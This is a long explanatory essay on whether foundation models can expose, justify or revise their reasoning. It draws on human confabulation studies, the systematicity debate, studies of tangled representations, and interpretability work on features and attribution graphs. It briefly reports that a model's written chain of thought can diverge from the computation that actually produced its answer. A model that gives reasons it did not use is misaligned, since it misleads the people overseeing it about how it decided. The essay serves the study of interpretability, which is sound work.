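# Statistical flexibility and conceptual transparency in foundation models: can large models expose, justify or revise their reasoning?

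## Foundation models and the three things asked of their reasoning

A foundation model is a large neural network trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, by its developers or by others. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University coined the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for systems such as BERT and GPT-3. The most familiar kind is now the language model behind a chatbot.

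Exposing, justifying and revising reasoning are different abilities, and a system may have one and lack the others. A common argument holds that foundation models have none of them, because training rewards a model for predicting text and succeeding at tasks, and neither requires concepts or inferences that a person could read. On this view, the reasons a chatbot gives whenever a user asks for them have little value. To judge which of the three abilities the argument applies to, we need to know roughly how a model gets from a question to an answer.

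### How a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each input token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In the usual design, the transformer, each layer first updates each list with information from the lists at earlier positions, so that the list for "it" can include information from "the dog" a few words before. The layer then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token.

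This involves two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the multipliers inside the layers, and GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. Training fixes the weights, so they stay the same whatever the user types. The activations are the numbers the layers compute from each input, so they change when the input does.

The first and longest phase of training consists of predicting the next token. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

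L = − Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text runs "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. Had the model given it 0.01, the token would have added about 4.6. Calculus tells the training program in which direction to nudge each weight so that the loss falls a little, and the program repeats the nudge over an enormous quantity of text. The formula has no term for concepts, rules or reasons. If any of these form inside the model, they form because they help with the prediction.

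Many recent models are trained further on problems whose answers a program can check. In outline, the model writes several attempts at a problem, such as one in mathematics, and a program rewards each attempt whose final answer matches the correct one. The training procedure then shifts the weights so that the tokens in the rewarded attempts become more probable. This is reinforcement learning, and the resulting models are called reasoning models. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys what researchers know about the effects of this training.

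These models have learned to write at length before answering. The intermediate text is called the chain of thought. A model without this training can also produce one if the user asks it to work step by step. This helps because one pass through the layers allows only a fixed number of operations, but every token the model writes becomes input for the next pass. Asked for 17 × 24, a model can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, and both numbers are then part of its input when it produces 408.

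In its simplest form, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the text before it can take any form that leads to correct answers. Hu and colleagues recount that while the Chinese company DeepSeek was developing DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, its researchers found that training with reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced unstructured output that mixed languages. They fixed these problems in DeepSeek-R1 itself by first training the model on written examples.

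### Three places to look for the reasoning

"The model's reasoning" could refer to the weights, to the activations or to the chain of thought.

A model's weights hold whatever it has learned, including anything that deserves to be called a method of inference. But the weights are the same for every question, so they cannot by themselves explain why the model gave a particular answer. The activations can, at least in principle. Given the weights and the input, they completely determine the probabilities of the next token, so a full account of them would leave nothing out. But they are hard to interpret because they are long lists of unlabelled numbers.

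A chain of thought, by contrast, is written in words that anyone can try to follow, but it is unclear how much the answer depends on it. The answer might be fixed during the model's first pass over the question, in which case the paragraphs that follow make no difference, or it might depend on an intermediate result in the third line. The two transcripts could look alike. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean the degree to which a chain of thought reflects the factors and steps that produced the answer.

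There is some evidence that reasoning models use the text they write to reach their answers. Studies in the survey by Hu and colleagues found that these models use about the same effective depth of layers per token as the models they were developed from, and attribute the improvement to longer contexts. On this account, more of the computation depends on what the model has already written. But a chain of thought can be useful overall even if a given sentence in it is misleading or contributes nothing. The survey lists divergence between the internal computation and the written chain among the known failures of reasoning models.

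### Flexibility and transparency

Statistical flexibility is the capacity to fit whatever regularities lower the training loss, without prescribed concepts or rules. Language models are highly flexible in this sense, and Bommasani and colleagues place them at the end of a long development in that direction. Before machine learning, programmers specified how to solve a task. Machine learning systems inferred the method from examples, though for hard tasks in language and vision, experts still designed the features, the properties of an image or sentence that the program would look at. From about 2010, deep learning systems learned the features too. In foundation models, even general abilities emerged from training. GPT-3, for example, could pick up a task from a description in the prompt, an ability nobody had specifically trained for or anticipated.

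A system is conceptually transparent when its conclusions depend on units and steps that a person can identify, understand and check. A readable commentary alongside the computation does not make a system transparent if it could be deleted without changing any conclusion.

Bommasani and colleagues argue that existing models are hard to understand because their power comes from emergence rather than explicit construction. This is a fair description of models in 2021, but flexibility does not logically entail opacity, because transparency depends on which solution training finds, not on the range of solutions it could have found. Suppose someone fits a ninth-degree polynomial, a curve with ten adjustable coefficients, to twenty points that lie exactly on the line y = 2x + 1. The fit returns 2x + 1 and sets the other eight coefficients to zero, so anyone can read off the rule. If some noise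 is added to the points, all ten coefficients take on irregular values and the rule becomes much harder to see, even though the method is just as flexible as before.

Giving up flexibility does not guarantee transparency either. A payroll program with forty thousand hand-written rules, patched by people who have since left the company, has no statistical flexibility, but possibly nobody understands it. Whether flexibility reduces transparency, and by how much, is therefore an empirical question about particular data, training methods and networks.

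### Exposing, justifying, revising

A model exposes its reasoning when it shows what produced its answer. This is a causal claim, and it fails if the model would have given the same answer without the factors it names. A model justifies an answer when it gives grounds that make the answer worth accepting. Those grounds must be true and support the conclusion, regardless of how the model reached it. A model revises its reasoning when it changes a premise and the conclusions that depend on it, while leaving its other conclusions unchanged.

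A pupil sees 7 × 8 and writes 56 because she knows the multiplication table by heart. When her teacher asks her to show why, she adds seven eights one at a time and writes 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48, 56. The derivation is valid, and it justifies the answer because a reader who had never seen a multiplication table could check it and be convinced. But it does not expose how she got the answer, since she had written 56 before she began to add. Saying "I know it by heart" would have exposed that, though it would have justified the answer only as far as her memory is reliable.

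A classmate who never learned the table might really add up seven eights and hand in the same sheet. It would expose his reasoning but not hers, and the teacher couldn't tell from the sheet which pupil did which. The teacher would have to find out something about the pupils themselves, for instance by interrupting the addition halfway and asking for the answer. Likewise, when a language model prints 56 and then, on request, a derivation, the text alone doesn't show whether the model reached 56 that way. Justification is easier to assess because the teacher needs only the sheet. The extreme case is a formal proof that a program has checked, which supports its theorem no matter what found it.

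For this pupil, revision would mean correcting a fact and whatever she derived from it, while leaving unrelated facts alone. Suppose she had memorised 7 × 8 = 54 and doubled it to get 7 × 16 = 108. The teacher then corrects the 54 to 56. If she works out 7 × 16 each time she needs it, she will next get 112. If she stored 108 as a separate fact, she will keep it, and it will contradict the corrected entry. The entry 6 × 8 = 48, which she learned separately, should not change. Revision therefore succeeds or fails according to how her other conclusions depend on the corrected one, which she may be unable to explain.

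The written derivation is far easier to revise than her memory. If she replaces every eight with a nine and adds again, she gets 63, but the table she memorized doesn't change. Similarly, correcting a line in a conversation with a language model doesn't change the model's weights. Changing the weights so that the model treats a proposition differently from then on is a separate task, which researchers call model editing.

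The abilities can also be separated in other combinations. A spreadsheet with hidden formulas revises every total that depends on a changed cell but exposes none of its reasoning. Someone who truthfully says "I guessed" exposes the origin of an answer without justifying it. An argument that training leaves a model with no readable concepts applies most directly to exposing reasoning, and would need further steps to apply to justifying or revising it.

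### How well people do

People often ask one another for reasons and mostly take the replies at face value, so human performance is the natural standard of comparison. The best-known evidence against this standard comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which describes two studies presented to passers-by in commercial establishments as a consumer survey. In one, 378 people evaluated four different nightgowns. In the other, 52 people evaluated four identical pairs of nylon stockings. The researchers asked people which article was of the best quality and then why they had chosen it.

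Position turned out to matter a good deal. People preferred the right-most stockings to the left-most by a factor of almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons. When the researchers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. (The result was a by-product. The researchers had been trying to influence the choices through the smell of the garments, and that did not work.)

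*Stranger than Fiction*, a 2017 article on everyday confabulation, discusses the shoppers as an example. It quotes a definition of confabulation as answering a question to which one lacks the answer, instead of saying "I don't know", with no intention to deceive. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people produce such answers by consulting a general theory of what tends to cause what. On their account, people cite the knit of the stockings rather than their place on the table because knit, like sheerness, is a plausible reason for liking stockings and place is not.

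If this theory is right, an outsider who shares the same general theories should do as well at explaining a choice as the person who made it. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this. Their subjects read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor and rated her in four respects. The experimenters varied five details between readers, including her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then estimated how each detail had swayed them, and a group of observers who had not read the file guessed what effect such details would have. For ratings of intelligence, where there are clear cultural ideas about what should count, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers did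 about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report is evidence of inner access only if it is more accurate than an informed outsider's. This criterion is demanding, and it can be applied without assuming what kind of system is doing the reporting.

The stocking result is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that their studies could not show that people are never accurate. They had also picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they added that their own predictions about what would influence whom were no more accurate than the subjects' reports.

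A more damaging objection is that position was at best a remote cause of the choices. Newell and Shanks took up this argument, which dates from the 1970s, in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). Shoppers examine such a row one item at a time, usually from left to right. Suppose each followed the rule "if this pair is no worse than the last, prefer this one". If the pairs are identical, this rule selects the right-most one. Position would then have affected only the order of inspection, and a shopper who said she chose by quality would have been correctly reporting her rule. To show otherwise, the researchers would have had to ask about the comparisons, but they asked about position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the same case, similarly argues that sceptics have mistaken the causes of a decision process for the process itself, and that only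 the process is a proper target of introspection.

If this is right, the shopper's case is the reverse of the pupil's. "It is the better quality" tells us something true about how she chose, so it partly exposes her reasoning, but it does not justify her choice, because the four pairs were the same. On the original reading, the remark neither exposes her reasoning nor justifies her choice. We cannot tell from the experiment which reading is correct, but either way it shows that people will give a fluent and sincere reason for a preference that no difference between the goods supports.

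Choice blindness provides a stronger case for confabulation. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* describes the first such experiment, in which people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. In some trials the experimenter swapped the pictures by sleight of hand, so that people were looking at the face they had rejected. Participants reported the swap in only 13 per cent of those trials. In most of the others they seem to have accepted the rejected face as their own choice and given reasons for it. Hidden sequential comparisons do not obviously explain this result.

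Both experiments used odd situations, with identical goods or a conjuring trick. People report the basis of their choices much more accurately when the options really differ. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes or films that varied in nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers fitted mathematical models to the choices to estimate the weights people had actually used, and compared these with the reported weights. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies with homes and 0.57 with films. A group of 147 decision scientists, asked to predict the result for homes, guessed 0.44 on average.

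Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the participants in the studies with homes relied on a single attribute and only had to name it. Excluding these participants still left correlations of 0.75 and 0.82. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 per cent got the method fully right, compared with the one in six expected from guessing. They also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, which shoppers seldom do.

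Morris and colleagues then ran a strict comparison with outsiders. Each observer saw all the choices of one participant and earned money for accurately describing how that participant had decided. The participants, who earned nothing extra for accuracy, still beat the observers, by 0.17 in the average correlation for homes and 0.25 for films. By Nisbett and Wilson's own criterion, people therefore sometimes have access to how they decided. That access ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal traits measured predicted who would have it. A language model that gives a sound reason it never used is doing something people also do, but it would be too generous to call that the human standard.

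## The argument that training at scale leaves no readable concepts

Set out step by step, the argument that foundation models can do none of these three things runs as follows.

1. Training rewards a model only for its outputs.
2. Many different internal organisations give the same outputs.
3. Of these, gradient descent (the repeated nudging of weights that lowers the loss) tends to find tangled ones.
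4. So a model trained at scale has no internal units that correspond to concepts or inferences.
5. Without such units, a model cannot expose, justify or revise its reasoning.

The first three steps support the fourth, and the fifth connects the fourth to the three abilities. Most people who make this argument defend only part of it, and their evidence bears on different steps.

### An older argument about symbols

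The argument goes back to a 1988 article in which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked the neural networks of that decade as theories of the mind. They started from the observation that anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" also seems able to understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". They called this systematicity.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, lay out how computing with symbols explains systematicity. A symbolic system stores "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" as I(a, b, c), where I stands for introducing and the other letters for the three people. To do this, it must already have the four symbols and a rule for combining them, which also let it form I(b, c, a), "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". Inference works the same way. A rule that replaces the first name with "someone" gives "Someone introduced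 Bill to Claire", and it works for any other names. A neural network doesn't have to work this way. It could represent the whole sentence by a pattern in which nothing corresponds to Ann.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's dispute was about what explains systematic behaviour, so good behaviour alone could not settle it. They did not deny that a network could behave systematically. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the point with a language of only four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A table with four entries would handle the language perfectly, but nothing about a table explains why it has all four entries rather than only three.

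Paul Smolensky, one of their chief opponents, agreed that defenders of networks had to give an explanation, and he tried to supply one. He proposed giving every role in a sentence, and everything that can fill a role, its own list of numbers, then multiplying each filler by its role and adding up the products. In "Ann saw Bill", for example, Ann could be (1, 2), Bill (3, 1), the role of seer (1, 1) and the role of seen (1, −1). The sum of the products is a grid with 4 and −2 in the first row and 3 and 1 in the second. Multiplying the grid by the role of seer gives (2, 4), which is Ann doubled, and multiplying it by the role of seen gives (6, 2), which is Bill doubled. The network therefore represents both people as parts of the sentence, even though no single number in the grid stands for either of them.

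Symbols may not guarantee systematicity either. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's objection that a machine could compute over the symbols "John", "loves" and "Mary" and represent "John loves Mary" without being able to represent "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that someone could contrive such a machine, but they note that it would need an extra rule to block the second sentence, so symbolic systems are still systematic by default. Their reply shifts the question from what an architecture guarantees to what it makes easy, which can also be asked about training.

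### Recent versions

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), which proposes a fixed format for recording the reasoning of AI systems, claims that reasoning is not in the language model at all. It gives three arguments. First, a language model learns which text tends to follow which, so it writes "because" where "because" is likely, whether or not it represents a cause. Second, chains of thought and reinforcement learning change what the model writes but not this mechanism. Third, a language model has no working components for the devices that theories of reasoning have developed over the centuries, such as the rebuttal, the burden of proof and the causal diagram.

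Chang and Chang then make a large concession by accepting that researchers have found internal states resembling models of the world, and evidence of planning ahead, inside trained networks. They still claim that training neither requires nor certifies causal meaning, and that any structure that emerges comes with no interface for checking it. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't establish the fourth step, because structure can exist without anyone having exposed it. It also gives little support to their blunter conclusion that getting a model to produce more reasoning-like text is fruitless.

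*On Building and Designing Foundation Models*, an essay from the Swiss technical university EPFL, makes the complaint more mildly. It accepts that building statistical links is a valuable form of thinking, but argues that science also needs models that can handle "what if" questions.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought*, also argue that today's models handle "what if" questions poorly. They discuss social simulation, in which language models play residents, planners or voters so that researchers can see how a population might respond to a policy. They argue that these agents produce plausible opinions with no underlying structure of beliefs. In one hypothetical example, simulated rural residents, coastal residents, planners and poor renters discuss a flood insurance mandate. The agents all settle on a single subsidy plan, citing "equity"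 and "resilience", and none of them mentions displacement or the loss of income from land.

More specifically, they argue that a model asked "What if surveillance were community-led?" mostly paraphrases its earlier opinion instead of working out what the change implies. They attribute this to a mismatch between next-token prediction and what belief, causal inference and revision require, and they propose their own design, GenMinds, which has explicit belief structures.

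One objection Li and colleagues answer is that simulating a population requires generalising about groups. They accept abstraction, but reply that language models abstract without representing how beliefs vary with combinations of age, race, class and experience, and so fall back on stereotypes. Another objection is that real people are inconsistent, so coherent agents would be unrealistic. They reply that they ask only for agents that can simulate a change of belief when an assumption changes, and add that a person's contradictions usually have a history that explains them, while a model's do not. This second reply is reasonable, but it turns the complaint into one about behaviour, because we can test whether a model can follow through a changed assumption without knowing anything about its internal units.

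### What the outputs leave open

The first step of the argument is true of the loss, but the outputs that training rewards include a great deal of written reasoning. A model that predicts the next line of a proof well has a lower loss than one that does not, so training favours whatever internal organisation helps with proofs. The design of the network and the format of its inputs also influence what forms inside, sometimes decisively, as the work on planetary orbits below shows.

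The second step is a mathematical fact. Suppose a network has two layers that only multiply, so that y = W₂W₁x, where x is the input, y the output and W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights. For any grid R that has an inverse,

y = (W₂R⁻¹)(RW₁)x.

The new network gives the same output for every input, but the numbers between its two layers are different. Here the difference is only a change of coordinates, like the same map drawn at another angle. Other differences are in the method used to reach the answer. The pupil memorised 7 × 8 while her classmate worked it out by addition, and no rotation would turn one method into the other.

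In the purely theoretical paper *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) makes a related point about causal models. If researchers can intervene only on what they observe, different internal mechanisms can produce the same result under every intervention, so those interventions cannot reveal an error in the mechanism. If outputs do not determine what is inside, a model's good answers cannot show whether its internals are orderly or messy.

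### Two networks that draw the same skull

Showing that gradient descent prefers tangled solutions requires looking inside networks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) does this with networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network draws one picture by taking every pixel's position and distance from the centre and returning a colour. Plotting any single neuron's response at every pixel also produces a picture, so the researchers could see how the image was built up neuron by neuron.

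The networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. The site showed 15 pictures at a time, the visitor picked one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm mutated their networks to make the next generation, occasionally adding neurons. The site set no target, and one line of descent produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull's network into ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then trained a network with the same layered design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the skull by gradient descent. The two pictures are effectively identical.

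The two networks differ internally. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network is a patchwork of patterns, many with fine detail that looks nothing like a skull, and left-right symmetry appears only in the final layer.

The researchers then varied one weight at a time and watched the picture. In the evolved network, one weight changed how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, every weight produced a meaningless distortion, and the symmetry almost always broke. (They selected the published examples to show both networks at their best, and released the complete set.)

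Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's condition a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network splits the information for a single concept into pieces that it uses separately, and entangled because changing one thing disturbs others that should be independent. They compare it to spaghetti code full of copied and slightly altered passages. They hypothesize that networks trained towards a specific objective tend to end up this way, and that large models may have the same condition even when their outputs are excellent.

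The researchers tested whether the trained network might be orderly in some other set of coordinates, like the two-layer network with R inserted. They replotted the neurons' responses along their main directions of variation, and they moved all the weights together in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of coordinates. The trained skull still fell apart, while the evolved one still changed in meaningful ways.

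It is less clear that gradient descent is the cause. Symmetry entered the skull's ancestry between iterations 20 and 36, well before any image looked like a skull, and later generations inherited it. An earlier study used the same kind of evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no human breeders, and it produced more bloated networks than the originals. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that the problem comes from pursuing a single fixed objective by any method, and they do not claim that every use of gradient descent must lead to it.

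The evolved and trained networks were also rewarded for somewhat different things. Picbreeder's visitors chose among mutated offspring, so a network had more success if small changes to it gave attractive variants. In effect, visitors selected networks partly for how well they varied, which the trained network's objective did not reward. If this is right, the evolved skull is evidence that a different reward can produce a readable network, but weaker evidence about what gradient descent would do with such a reward.

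It is unclear how far these findings carry over to language models. The skull network was trained on every pixel it would ever have to colour and never had to draw a second skull, so it lost nothing by learning the left and right halves separately. A language model has to predict text that was not in its training data, and there a general method has an advantage over a collection of special ones. Kumar and colleagues raise this issue themselves. They suggest that a network trained on trillions of skulls might at some point unify the two halves, or might become more fractured while its loss improved.

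They offer some signs of fracture in larger models. GPT-3 correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things in all three trials. When they asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but it could have had either one procedure for adding or enough special cases to include this one. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but failed with an ape's. These are a few trials on models that are now old, and inconsistent answers are at best indirect evidence of a model's internal representations. The third step is well supported for small networks trained to copy one fixed picture, but for language models it is a plausible conjecture.

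### Orbits without gravity

The orbit study comes closer to how language models learn, because it uses the same kind of network and training. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in planets' positions in systems it had not seen.

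Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law for the force between two bodies,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out whether the transformer had anything like this law, the researchers trained it a little further on a new task, which was to predict the force on a planet. Their reasoning was that a learner who already relied on Newton's law should need only a few examples. The model's force predictions for our own solar system were poor.

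The researchers next trained the model on forces from ten thousand solar systems and used a formula-searching program to find the law implied by its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, none of which made physical sense. In one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they used a comparison model with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

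The same group found something similar in Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's pieces. They trained several kinds of network on the moves of millions of games, and the networks' preferred next move was legal about 90 per cent of the time. When they trained a network further to reconstruct the board from the moves, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. We would expect this from the first step of the argument, because training rewarded predicting moves. The networks kept the distinctions that legal moves depend on and lost some of the others.

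These results show that a network can predict accurately without the concepts a physicist or an Othello player would use, but they don't rule out that the networks had other concepts. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they had to specify in advance the structure they were testing for. A negative result therefore shows that Newton's law did not guide the model on new tasks, but doesn't identify what guided it instead.

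A follow-up study by Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), *From Kepler to Newton*, gives a partial answer. It traces part of the failure to how the original study divided space. The original study cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin an unrelated list of numbers, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours, and it did so only roughly. Without a good map of space, a model can't work out distances, let alone a force that depends on them.

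Liu and colleagues therefore gave their transformers plain coordinates and added random noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then searched the activations for physical quantities. When the network was given the last 100 positions, its activations encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly, with a score of 0.998, and the force less precisely, at about 0.9. When it was given only the last two positions, the force scored 0.999 and the ellipse about 0.9. The first network, which predicted better, resembles Kepler's account of orbits as ellipses, and the second resembles Newton's account of the force.

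The length of the context thus determined which of the two concepts formed, and both appear in standard physics textbooks. The simulated orbits were simpler than those in the original study, and the researchers had to know which quantities to look for. The method can also show that a quantity is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Still, the result is evidence against the view that training for prediction produces no recognisable concepts. The network in the original study may have lacked the expected concept simply because the task, as set up, did not require it.

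### From tangled to absent

The fourth step, that there are no units at all, does not follow from the first three, which support only a tendency towards tangled solutions. Smolensky's grid is a counterexample, since Ann and Bill are mixed together in all four numbers but both can be recovered exactly.

The pieces of a fractured representation can also be readable. As part of their evidence for fracture, Kumar and colleagues mention a rule that other researchers found in a network trained on Othello. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Anyone who knows the board can follow this. But the network contains many such rules, each for a small part of the board, and none covers how capturing works in general. A reader could understand every rule and still be unable to explain how the network plays, as with the payroll program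 and its forty thousand rules. A more careful fourth step would therefore be that a scaled model may have units that are too numerous, too local or too mixed up for a person to use. Researchers have identified features and circuits inside language models, and how much of a model these account for has to be judged from those findings.

Another reply to the fourth step is that models succeed on new problems. A collection of special cases helps only with the cases it covers, so a model that solves problems unlike those it trained on presumably has something more general inside. The strength of this reply depends on how new the problems are. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer on many small invented languages, in which some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations such as "repeat three times". The model then had to apply an operation to a word it had seen only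 on its own. They reported in *Nature* in 2023 that the model was as systematic as people, and presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined the model in 2026 and found that it did poorly on rules even slightly outside its training range and was unsystematic on many problems within it. But this was a specialised network, and *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds the evidence for large language models more positive. It judges the remaining gap between networks and people to be smaller than ever, and points out that people also often use heuristics that depart from the symbolic ideal. As models handle a wider range of unfamiliar problems, it becomes harder to believe that they contain only special cases. But a general structure need not be readable, so even complete success would not guarantee a model whose reasoning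 we could follow.

### What the three abilities require

The fifth step is the weakest. If a model had no units that correspond to concepts, exposing its reasoning would be difficult, because there would be no intermediate steps for a report to describe. But a report can also identify the parts of the input that affected the output, and we can check that by changing them. Nisbett and Bellows measured how much a spilled cup of coffee affected people's opinion of a job applicant without examining anything inside those people, and the same experiment works on a model whose internals nobody can read.

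Justification needs even less, since only the stated grounds have to hold up. Chang and Chang's own *TRACE* proposal is an example. They want a system to record each claim with its evidence, test results and a verdict, and to store a memory or approve a plan only if it has such a record. In their main illustration, a model confidently predicts that a flood rescue plan will succeed, but the record shows that the prediction lies outside the conditions for which the model has support. The system holds the plan back, requests a drone observation, revises the claim and approves a different route. Chang and Chang have not yet tested this in practice. But they cannot consistently accept the fifth step, because if the system works, it will have justified one decision and revised another while being built around a model that they think contains no reasoning.

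Users can also check much of what they want from explanations without looking inside the model. Queloz argues in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability* that people who use a model, as opposed to those who build it, need its statements to be systematic in a broader sense than Fodor and Pylyshyn's. When an explanation disappoints users, it is often because it contradicts something else the model has said, has no rational connection with its other statements, or relies on too many principles or none. Users can look for these faults in a transcript because they concern relations between statements. Readable activations are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting Queloz's demand.

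The fifth step is stronger when applied to revision. Nobody can open the trained skull's mouth by adjusting one weight, and correcting an entangled network is likely to change things that should have stayed the same. Thomas's central complaint about current systems is that we can retrain them but cannot edit one mechanism at a time. Even so, the spreadsheet with hidden formulas showed that revision does not require units a person can read. Readable units are not enough either, since a network could store 7 × 8 and 7 × 16 in two clearly labelled places and update only one of them. And a system that keeps its premises in a written record can revise them there without any change to its weights. The failures that Li and colleagues describe therefore matter whatever their cause, but they do not show that the cause is a lack of internal causal structure. A model might paraphrase its old opinion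 for other reasons, such as training that made that kind of answer likely.

People cannot read the mechanisms in their own heads, yet they give good arguments and change their minds, so they are an obvious test of the fifth step. Li and colleagues consider a version of this objection, that people also make up their reasons afterwards. They reply that even imperfect human reasons draw on memory, values and some model of causes, while a language model's reasons have no such basis. The study of home and film choices gives some support to the claim about people, though it fits less well with the people who defended a face they had rejected. The claim about language models assumes what the fourth step was supposed to prove.

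Their answer credits people with an underlying structure, whether or not anyone can read it, which shows that the phrase "such units" is ambiguous. If it means units that exist in some form, the fifth step may be true of revision, but the fourth is unsupported, because tangled units still exist. If it means units that a person can read, the fourth step is more plausible, but people are counterexamples to the claim that justification and revision depend on such units. The argument then applies only to exposing reasoning, and whether it succeeds there depends on how much of a trained network researchers can learn to read.

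## What has been found inside trained models

The simplest way to look for concepts in a network is to take one neuron, a single number in one layer, and see which inputs increase it. This method worked for the evolved skull, where different neurons corresponded to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. It mostly fails for language models, because a typical neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers have had more success with combinations of neurons.

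### More features than neurons

A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to something recognisable in the input or output, such as the city of Dallas or a number ending in 9. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, mention superposition as one likely reason neurons are hard to interpret. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has neurons, so it cannot give each feature its own neuron.

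Suppose a layer has only two neurons but needs to represent three features. It can give them three directions at equal angles:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87).

When only B is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the results. This gives about 1 for B and about −0.5 for both A and C. If the layer then sets negative results to zero, only the result for B remains positive. The same check works for A and C, but neither neuron can be interpreted by itself. The first is high for A and low for B and C, while the second is high for B, low for C and zero for A.

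Features stored this way interfere with each other. If A and B are both present, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the check measures each feature at only half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out to (0, 0) and nothing can recover them. The scheme therefore works only if few features are present at once, which is realistic for language because any one topic, such as Dallas, appears in very little text. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions than neurons, with little interference between most pairs. Smolensky's grid had no interference because its two roles were at right angles, but lists of two numbers have room for only two such roles.

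If language models store features like this, a model can have a Dallas feature without having a Dallas neuron. It is hard to find the directions without knowing in advance what they stand for.

### From features to a graph

Lindsey and colleagues looked for them by training a second network to imitate part of the first. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. The second network imitates only the stage of each layer that transforms each position's list separately, and it has 30 million features to do it with. A simple version of such training minimises

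‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + …),

where y is the output of the original stage, ŷ is the imitation's output, a₁, a₂ and so on are the strengths of the features (never below zero), and λ is a constant. The first term penalises errors. The second penalises active features, so that only a few of the millions are active on any given token. To find out what a feature stands for, the researchers read passages of text in which it is active and give it a label.

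The researchers then run the imitation in place of the original stage on one prompt. They copy how information moved between positions in the original model, and add a correction wherever the imitation's numbers differ from the original's. With these held fixed, they can calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later feature and to the output token. This gives them an attribution graph, with features as nodes and their effects on each other as arrows. The graph is usually enormous, so they delete the weak parts and group related features by hand.

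One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin".

So far, this describes the imitation, and it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers went back to the original and changed the features there. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave completions that were not capitals. And when they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". (Part of the agreement between a graph and such a test is automatic, because the technique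 holds the early layers at values the researchers choose, so they gave most weight to changes in the model's output.)

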